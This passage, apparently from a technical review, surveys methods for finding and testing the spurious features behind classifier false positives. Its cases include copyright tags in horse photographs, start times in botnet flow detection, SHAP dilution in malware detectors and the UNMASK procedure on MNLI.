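They applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One of their two classifiers was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small local patterns and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. On the horse photographs, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth, and SpRAy found four groups. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group and the wooden hurdles of show-jumping in another. In the other two, they highlighted a copyright tag in a corner of the picture, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other.

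About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website. The classifier no longer detected a horse in a horse photograph after Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag, and it detected one in a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they added the tag. Test scores had not revealed the problem, since the Fisher vector model's average precision for horses (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network that ignored the tag.

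This example also shows why one should explain correct positives as well as errors. SpRAy found the tag in photographs that the classifier got right. Such tags were distinctive of horse photographs, so they had little chance to cause errors on the test data. They would have caused false positives once the classifier received tagged photographs without horses.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. SpRAy was more impressive on the neural network, where it found a fault that manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. The researchers had made photographs square by repeating the edge pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane.

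The two copyright-tag groups contain the same feature, but SpRAy separated them because the tag fell on different cells of the grid. For the same reason, a feature that can appear anywhere in a picture may be scattered over many groups or form none. Delzer and Bender recommend computing the scores at a deeper layer of the network in these cases, since deeper layers tend to respond to objects and textures wherever they are. Scores from deeper layers also help with features that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a step that uses the eigenvectors to place every heatmap on a two-dimensional map, where people can look for groups by eye.

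*Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts in Real and AI-Generated Image* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) flags images one at a time. For each class, Dammu and Shah train a second model to predict when the classifier will be wrong, then use SHAP on that model to map the features they consider robust. They flag an image if this map differs enough from the image's Grad-CAM heatmap. The method showed that one classifier relied on tennis courts to recognise rackets and on tracks to recognise trains. However, it flagged 35% to 40% of each test set, and Dammu and Shah did not measure how many of those flags a person would confirm. Many flags repeated the same few patterns, so a developer would still want to group them.

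### Features missing from the misclassified input

All these methods search only the inputs they explain, so they can miss a feature whose absence causes a false positive. With the benign skin lesions, heatmaps of the correct negatives could have shown the patch that the false positives lacked. This is less of a problem with tables, because every column has a value in every row.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, search the training images instead. They fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training images with sheep. On test images, which had no squares, the network often classified sheep as cows. These errors are false positives if "cow" is the positive class. For one misclassified sheep, the Grad-CAM heatmap mainly highlighted the animal, so it did not show what caused the error.

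Their method first scores each training image by its influence on the test image:

S = cos( ∇L(test), ∇L(train) )

L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights. One more training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image if S is positive, and increase it if S is negative. The method then takes the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels to show which parts of that image S is most sensitive to. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the pixel map highlighted the square.

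To test whether the maps identify the right pixels, Bacha and George took 1,000 pairs of training and test images from another dataset. They kept the 20% of training pixels with the highest scores, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained for one step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead.

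The evidence for missing features in particular is weaker. In another experiment, Bacha and George added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a training set. As that percentage grew, more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. But the test images were ships with the patch pasted in, so an ordinary heatmap might also have highlighted it. The remaining evidence is the sheep experiment, which the paper illustrates with a single test image.

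### A falsely flagged network flow

Nadeem and colleagues followed the procedure from explanation to retraining on a detector for botnets, networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. The dataset, CTU-13, has about 65 million benign and 1.5 million malicious flows. A flow summarises one connection in 12 columns, including its start time, ports and number of bytes. The detector combined many small decision trees and had a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives that the classifier passes, so random guessing gives 50%.)

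They used SHAP and LIME to explain 140 test flows: 50 true positives, 50 true negatives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives. The table shows the absolute scores for one randomly chosen false positive.

| Column | Value | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection state | code 54 | 0.234 | 0.01 |
| Bytes from the source | 186 | 0.176 | 0.00 |
| Start time | 17 August 2011, 15:00 | 0.121 | 0.14 |
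| Destination port | 80 | 0.112 | 0.12 |
| Source port | 1703 | 0.111 | 0.17 |
| Total packets | 8 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

The two methods share only the start time among their top three features. Across all 140 flows, Nadeem and colleagues report a 25.5% disagreement rate for the top three. If that rate is the share of top-three places filled by different features, the methods agreed on about two of the three on average, and agreed less than that on this flow.

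Rankings can also change between training runs on the same data. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024), the top three features of decision trees trained on one dataset differed between explanation methods and between random seeds. On another dataset, three methods agreed on the top two features for every seed. Repeating the ranking with a second method and a few retrained models is an easy way to check whether it is stable.

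Nadeem and colleagues blame the false positive in the table on the connection state (code 54) and the number of bytes (value 186), because both values occur almost exclusively in malicious training flows. They rely on counts from the training data for this, since an attribution score for "connection state" doesn't show what is wrong with code 54. But SHAP gives the two values opposite signs, so only one of them can have pushed the flow towards "malicious".

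They judged different features spurious. Across all the explained flows, the detector relied strongly on the destination port, the source port and the start time. They accepted the destination port and rejected the other two. Start time identifies when the researchers recorded their attacks, and future traffic will have start times outside the training data. Moving one benign flow's start time back by four weeks changed its classification from malicious (65% probability) to benign (94%). The operating system usually assigns source ports arbitrarily, but the infected machines in CTU-13 used only a small range of them.

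Nadeem and colleagues then retrained the detector without the two columns. Its balanced accuracy fell from 86.4% to 74.4%, and that of a simple decision tree fell from 83.6% to 58.1%. They call this an improvement, arguing that the old figures depended on patterns that would not hold elsewhere. They are probably right about the old figures, but that doesn't show that the new detector raises fewer false alarms. They give no false-positive rate and did not test on traffic from another source. On CTU-13 itself, the detector's drop means that the sum of its false-positive rate and its share of missed attacks rose from 27% to 51%. The retrained detector could also still use the connection state and byte count that they had blamed for the false positive.

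*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) shows how far timestamps can inflate a test result. In its dataset, each type of attack has its own recording period. Adding timestamps to columns that describe traffic behaviour raised a tree-based detector's macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over attacks and benign traffic, from 92.6% to 99.3%. The test used recording sessions that were not in the training data, but they came from the same periods as the training sessions, so the detector could still use timestamps to identify attacks. If accuracy on such data falls after the start time is removed, that is not a reason to put it back.

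Removing suspected columns can still make a detector miss real attacks. The same detector scored higher with behaviour columns alone (92.6%) than with addresses, ports and protocol details included (88.4%), although the standard deviation over three runs was 6 to 8 points. But its recall on DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine quietly contacts its controller, fell from 27.8% to zero. Beaconing makes up only 0.2% of the attack flows, so this loss barely changes the overall score. Checking recall for each type of attack before deleting a column would reveal such losses.

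### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the data they suit and in what they require.

| Method | Suits | Labels needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | Text, tables | True classes, to identify false positives | Scores for a few hundred inputs or more |
| Compare datasets | Text, tables with matching columns | None for comparing scores | A second dataset for the same task |
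| SpRAy | Images, especially with features in fixed positions | Classes, then one judgement per group | A heatmap for every image; access to the network |
| Training feature attribution | Images, when a feature may be missing | Classes of the training images | A gradient for every training image; access to the network and its training data |

A team that can only send inputs to a classifier and read its outputs, as with most commercial services, is largely limited to the first two, using LIME or Kernel SHAP. SpRAy also helps a team that plans to retrain, because once a person has named a group, all its images can be labelled for the spurious feature at once. Many repair methods need these labels, and the team would otherwise have to add them one image at a time. Delzer and Bender found the labels less dependable for complex features and very small groups.

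Every entry in the table depends on human judgement. Wang and colleagues needed three answers per word to their question about sentiment, or 150 for a list of 50 words, and ordinary crowd workers could provide them. Rejecting the source port required someone who knew how operating systems assign ports and how the researchers had set up their infected machines.

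## How reliably attribution reveals a spurious feature

Attribution revealed the copyright tag in the horse photographs and the snow behind the wolves. These successes don't show how often it fails, because nobody reports a spurious feature they haven't noticed. To measure reliability, researchers deliberately add a spurious feature to the training data, train some models that rely on it and some that don't, and check whether the explanations differ.

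### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used three sets of images: X-rays of children's hands in five bone-age classes, X-rays of knees in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a small text tag (the hospital label "MGH" on the hand X-rays), a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

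Before generating any explanations, the researchers checked that the models relied on the spurious signal. They added the signal to images that a model had not assigned to the chosen class and counted how many switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of signal and class.

They then tested four attribution methods. Two of them, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, appeared earlier. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Three measures compare the resulting heatmaps:

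- **Known-signal detection** compares the spurious model's heatmap for an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the heatmaps of the spurious and normal models on images without the signal. A high score is bad, because a developer who saw only such images would notice nothing odd.
- **False alarm** compares the heatmaps of the two models on images with the signal. A high score is bad here too, because the heatmap then looks much the same whether or not the model relies on the signal.

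All three use an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
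|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

For someone who knows to look for a tag, the heatmaps are fairly good at showing it. Known-signal scores were somewhat lower on knees (0.47 to 0.76) and higher on dogs (0.71 to 0.88), and the stripes gave similar results. Blur was much harder, with scores between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

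The false alarms are the more serious problem for anyone planning a repair. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal model's heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a model that relies on the tag. The next table lists those scores beside the spurious model's.

| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
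|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the two kinds of model are nearly indistinguishable by their attributions. With the plain gradient, the model that ignored the tag matched the "relies on the tag" pattern slightly better than the model that relied on the tag.

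The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the methods do not reveal a signal the tester doesn't know about. But three of the four scores for the tag on hand X-rays are below 0.4, which is only weak similarity on their scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Some of that difference may come from training the two networks separately, but the paper gives no score for a pair of normal models, which would show how much. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and a vague difference elsewhere would not lead anyone to suspect a tag.

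This measure may understate how reliably attribution reveals a spurious feature to someone who starts from false positives. If the feature is correlated with the positive class, many of the false positives it causes will contain it, so explaining those errors means examining images that contain the feature. This advantage disappears if the held-out data has few such errors, as with the copyright tag, or if the feature's absence causes the errors.

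Knowing what to look for also helps other kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when given them as concepts, and it raised no false alarms on normal models, but it missed the blur. *DDxBasis* (2026) reported detecting a green dot planted in skin images. In all three runs, an image-and-text model ranked "a green dot" first among the candidate descriptions, which included clinical terms and five other colours. But the method had located the dot inside the classifier by comparing each image with and without it, which only someone who already suspects the dot can do.

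### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend deploying it. Half the conditions included a warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

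| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people given no warning, those who saw heatmaps rated the spurious model lower than those who saw only predictions, but the heatmap group's median rating was still the midpoint of the scale. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. Explanations had a much larger effect in the easier wolf and husky case.

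### A more favourable result

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores are hard to interpret. They constructed an ideal set of heatmaps, which highlighted a planted stripe exactly when they should, and a useless set made of random noise. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for the ideal set and 0.996 for the noise, and known-signal detection was 1.000 and 0.965. (Adebayo and colleagues got almost zero for two images of random noise, so the scores must depend heavily on how the noise is scaled.)

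Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted feature, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on labelled explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested whether it could sort explanations from the remaining 60 models by kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 50% means the explanations contain nothing it can use. The ideal heatmaps scored 82.3% and the noise 51.2%.

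The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, which runs from 0 when they are identically distributed to 1 when they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues found that their classifiers were seldom good enough for this to hold, so they report accuracy instead.

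The tests of real explanations used dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated images of simple shapes. The planted features were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and faint noise over the whole image. The table gives the accuracy for heatmaps from integrated gradients. "Unrelated images" lack the planted feature and belong to a class never paired with that feature.

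| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Lists of influential training images scored between 67.5% and 88.7%, and a concept-based explanation method scored between 56.9% and 74.4%. Every score is above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier could recognise a spurious model almost perfectly from heatmaps in which a person would see nothing wrong.

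The two papers are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a person would notice the problem, while Cardozo and colleagues ask whether the explanation contains any trace of it. The classifier used by Cardozo and colleagues had also learned from 70 models known to rely on the same feature it was later tested on, so the feature was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. No developer has that help, and getting it would require a similar collection of models for every feature that might be a problem.

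Even then, the classifier would flag a model without identifying the spurious feature, and its flags would often be wrong. Suppose one model in ten relies on a spurious feature, and the classifier correctly judges 80% of the models that do and 80% of those that do not. Out of 100 models, it would flag 8 of the 10 that have the problem and 18 of the 90 that do not, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

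### Features that stand out in the image

Heatmaps partly reflect the image itself, which is one reason for false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

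Networks trained on the uneven version used the watermark. They ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time on similarly uneven test data, but 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The experiment tested whether heatmaps would show the difference between these networks and the others.

Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute attribution inside the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 for test images with a watermark and about 1 for the same images without it, whichever version the network was trained on. Across five attribution methods, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the network was trained on uneven or even watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. The highest ratios came from networks trained without any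 watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, also highlighted the watermark.

Brightness also affected some methods' scores. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, the networks were about as accurate as before, but some methods gave the watermark's area a lower score with the watermark than without it. For integrated gradients, this is likely because the method multiplies the average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a bright pixel therefore scores higher than a dark one with the same average slope.

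These tests included layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings that had highlighted the copyright tag in the horse photographs. Such heatmaps can evidently highlight a mark that gives the model no information about the class. Editing the photographs gave better evidence about the horse classifier than the heatmaps did.

Signed scores might have separated the networks better than absolute ones, because the watermark should push towards "dog" mainly in networks that learned the association. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond images. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study of text classifiers in which an attribution method's success depended on the task and the planted feature.

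### Features that go together

Columns in a table are often correlated, which causes different attribution errors from those caused by edges and bright spots in images. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves several results about these errors for programs that scan Windows files for malware. The proofs depend on how SHAP fills in features that it treats as missing. Conditional SHAP draws their values from files that match the known features, while interventional SHAP draws them from any files, as if the features were independent.

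A hypothetical malware detector uses only whether a file is packed, meaning compressed in a way that hides its code. It gives packed files a malware score of 0.9 and other files 0.1. Half of all files are packed, so the average score is 0.5. A harmless packed installer scores 0.9 and becomes a false positive. If packing is the only column in the data table, its SHAP value for the installer is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

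**Diluted credit.** Now add three columns that always agree with packing, such as different measures of how random the file's bytes look. The detector ignores them. Under conditional SHAP, knowing any one of the four columns reveals whether the file is packed, so whichever enters first gets all the credit and the others get none. Each column comes first in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets 0.1. With m such columns, the value for each is

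φ = (f(x) − average output) / m

An engineer reading down a ranked list might stop before reaching any of the columns that carry the same information, even though their scores add up to 0.4. Adding their scores together avoids this.

**Credit for an unused feature.** The agreement between columns doesn't have to be perfect. Replace the three columns with one that records whether the file contains few readable strings, and suppose that 80% of files with few strings are packed. The average score of those files is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a detector that uses only feature B, the conditional SHAP value of an unused feature R is

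φ(R) = ½ × (average output when R has this value − average output overall)

For the installer, which has few strings, that is ½ × (0.74 − 0.5) = 0.12. The detector doesn't use strings, so deleting the column would not change any decision.

The same formula can give an attribution with the opposite sign if the files used for the averages change. In every row of the table below, the detector and the installer are the same, and half of all files are packed.

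| Share of few-string files that are packed | SHAP value of packing | SHAP value of few strings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.52 | −0.12 |

Depending on the background data, having few strings seems to count for malware, against it, or not at all.

Interventional SHAP gives packing 0.4 and strings 0 in every row, which is what a debugger would want. However, it runs the detector on combinations of features that do not occur in real files. Suppose every packed file has few strings and every other file has many. A second detector gives all of these files 0.1, but would give 0.9 to a packed file with many strings if one existed. For an ordinary packed file, interventional SHAP gives packing +0.2 and few strings −0.2, even though this detector gives every real file the same score. Mohseni and colleagues prove that whenever groups of features are statistically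 dependent, inputs made by mixing features from different files have a different distribution from real files. They measured such dependence in three public malware datasets.

The interventional version is usually better for finding features that a classifier uses, because it gives a score of zero to any feature the classifier doesn't use. Its scores can still be misleading if the classifier behaves strangely on unrealistic inputs.

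Mohseni and colleagues also tested dilution on real detectors by duplicating columns. With 20 columns and one copy of each, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% the formula predicts. When they varied the number of copies up to 100, the average loss was about 45% for one type of detector and 38% for another. In the second type, some originals lost over 80% while others gained.

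It is less clear whether this confirms the proof. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it explains the uneven losses by how training selects between identical columns, which implies that the detectors were retrained on the larger tables. A retrained detector may use the copies, in which case they should get some credit. Either way, duplicated information can push an important feature down the list.

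LIME has a similar problem with unrealistic inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) used LIME to explain 250 predictions on census data, varying only how it generated altered copies of each record. Switching from LIME's standard procedure to one that kept realistic combinations of features changed the top-ranked feature in 90.0% of cases. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of the standard copies as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records it had not seen before.

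### Comparing with an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation that looks just as convincing for it is poor evidence about a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard analysis, they found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

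The paper turns the comparison into a statistical test. One chooses a number that describes how good the explanation is, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

When none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. For attribution, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the effects of changing the features.

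The paper's own experiments test probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much more accurately than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. A probe's accuracy can therefore come from information already present in the words, even when the network's training has added little.

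*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) randomised only the final part of an image network, which turns internal features into a class decision. Heatmaps from LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals. The correlation was 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, as expected, because it summarises the network's internal activations without using the class decision. LayerCAM had also been the strongest of the existing methods at placing its highest score on the right object, so a heatmap can evidently point to the right object while showing very little about why the classifier chose a class.

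However, an untrained network's heatmap does not have to be blank. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that training only the final linear layer of a network with otherwise random weights can give 4% accuracy on a standard 1,000-class test, compared with 0.1% from guessing. It therefore recommends a weaker requirement, that the heatmap should change noticeably as the network's weights become random.

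Differences in output scale can also distort the comparison between trained and untrained networks. If the trained network produces larger raw outputs, removing any feature may cause a larger drop, even if the feature is unimportant. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses 100 random final layers per network design as one of its controls. To account for scale, it divides each effect by the spread of the classifier's outputs on real images.

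An explanation that passes this test depends on training, but the model may not rely on the suspected feature. In the watermark experiment, the watermark scored highest in networks that were fully trained on data without watermarks. A stricter control is a network trained on data in which the feature is equally common in every class. If the feature scores as high there as in the original classifier, the score is not evidence that the classifier relies on it. Building this control requires identifying the feature first and then labelling or editing the training data, which is much of the work needed to fix the classifier.

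### Acting on a score

A high attribution score is only a reason to test a feature. Before testing, it helps to add up the scores of correlated columns and check whether the ranking changes with different background data. Tests should also cover features that attribution did not identify, such as image blur or recording time, if someone who knows how the data was collected has reason to suspect them.

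## Checking that the classifier depends on a suspected feature

A feature can predict the label in the training data without the classifier using it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviews in which "pizza" usually comes with praise and "sushi" with complaints. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, although changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment. A classifier trained on these reviews might rely on "pizza" or only on "amazing", and the word counts would be the same either way. Counts can also miss a feature that matters. If "not" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, it doesn't predict the label by itself, but adding it to a review can reverse the sentiment.

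The planted-signal experiments showed that attribution scores can highlight a feature the classifier ignores, even though the scores describe the classifier as well as the data. Testing the classifier's decisions directly is safer, either by comparing error rates between groups of real inputs or by editing the feature out of individual inputs.

### Comparing false-positive rates

The comparison of error rates needs only labelled data. Among truly negative inputs, let a and b again be the false-positive rates with and without the feature, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of inputs in the two groups. If the classifier treats the feature as evidence for the positive class, a should be higher than b. To check that chance does not explain the difference, compute

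z = (a − b) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

where p is the false-positive rate on all these inputs together. If the feature made no difference, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time.

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 60 of 500 harmless comments that contain an identity word and 190 of 9,500 that don't. Then a is 12%, b is 2% and z is about 14. With ten times as many comments, a difference of only half a percentage point would pass the test, so the size of the difference matters as well as z.

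As with the skin lesions, a difference between groups doesn't show that the feature causes the errors. For example, comments that mention social groups may also be angrier than others. The comparison is still a quick way to shorten a list of suspected features before running slower tests.

### Editing the feature out

A counterfactual edit is a minimal change to an input that removes or adds one feature and leaves the true label as it was. It allows a comparison between each input and a copy of itself, so other differences between the groups no longer matter. For input j, the change in the classifier's output is

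Δⱼ = p(positive | edited input j) − p(positive | original input j)

A negative average means that removing the feature lowers the score. If s is the standard deviation of the changes over n inputs, the paired t-test uses

t = average Δ / (s / √n)

If the changes for four flagged comments are −0.40, −0.30, −0.10 and 0, the average is −0.20 and t is −2.2. With so few comments, a t of that size could easily be due to chance. Forty comments with the same average and spread would give a t of −6.9.

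If an edit lowers a comment's score from 0.95 to 0.75, the classifier depends on the edited feature, but it still flags the comment if its threshold is 0.5. It is therefore worth editing the false positives and counting how many the classifier then passes, which gives a rough estimate of how many errors a repair could remove.

Delzer and Bender describe programs that search for the smallest meaningful change to an input that flips a classifier's decision. If such a program flips a smile detector's decision by making a watermark more opaque, without changing the mouth, the detector may be relying on the watermark.

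### UNMASK, an automated procedure

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine both tests. Their main experiment uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. The procedure works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false. One rule checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.
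2. Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, checks each rule against its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After the removal of broken rules and duplicates, 172 of 625 candidates remained.
3. A statistical filter keeps rules that go with a label in 70% of the pairs and again in the other 30%. It uses Fisher's exact test, with a correction for the number of rules, and requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The ten features with the best combined scores for strength, coverage and precision go forward.
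4. The false-positive comparison screens those ten, with the associated label as the positive class and a threshold of p < 0.01.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove a feature. The Python rule confirms that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label. If the label has changed, GPT-4o tries again.
6. A feature counts as confirmed if the edits lower the probability of its associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01 in the paired t-test.

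The odds ratio in step 3 divides the odds of a label when the feature is present by the odds when it is absent. For negation words in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction", the ratio is 2.86. About 53% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 28% of the rest.

All ten features passed the false-positive comparison on both models. The edits confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. These are five of the ten:

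| Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change, BERT | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
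| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it. This is true in general, but the row is poor evidence for it, because "not confirmed" here leaves open whether the model exploits the correlation. The average change is almost the same as for negation words, and the test had only 27 pairs. They put its chance of detecting an effect of that size at 34%, which matches a threshold of p < 0.05. At the 1% threshold in their decision rule, the chance is only about 15%, and raising it to 80% would take around 120 pairs.

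The edited pairs also had true labels that agreed with the feature. For the negation rule, they were real contradictions. The results therefore show that the classifier depends on the feature, but not how many false positives would disappear without it.

On two collections of film reviews, the statistical filter selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty features occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them, with average changes of −0.3 and −0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava still used the unconfirmed features for a repair. Accuracy fell from 92.07% to 91.85% on the same kind of reviews and from 79.0% to 75.3% on a set of tweets, but rose by about a point on one other dataset.

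They interpret this as the test correctly rejecting words that belong to the task. But the classifier may still use "terrible". An edit that removes the word but keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative wording, and the classifier can respond to that instead.

Like attribution, the test doesn't show which features are legitimate. On CivilComments, it confirmed all ten candidate features, and the largest effect (−66.8 points on BERT) came from derogatory words such as "idiot", which are a legitimate sign of toxicity.

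### False positives after the repair

The repairs built on UNMASK's features had mixed effects on false positives. The clearest reduction was on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap, half of which follow and half of which do not. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, a gain of 12.58 points, with a training method that gives less credit for whatever a small model can predict from the confirmed features alone. If "follows" is the positive class, the false-positive rates were:

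| How the hypothesis reuses the premise | Ordinary training | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | 90.5% | 44.5% |
| An unbroken run of words | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| A complete phrase or clause | 94.7% | 65.3% |

The results in the first row varied widely after the repair, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points over three runs. Recall also seems to have fallen. The paper reports recall above 97% for nearly every method, but its accuracy figures imply a drop from about 99% to 93%.

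On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the Python rules to divide the training comments into groups, then applied Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy over 16 combinations of label and identity rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic groups worked at least as well.

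That gain came from catching more toxic comments that mention Christians, which were BERT's worst group before the repair, not from reducing false positives. Most comments in the collection are harmless, so the drop in overall accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0% probably means that false positives increased.

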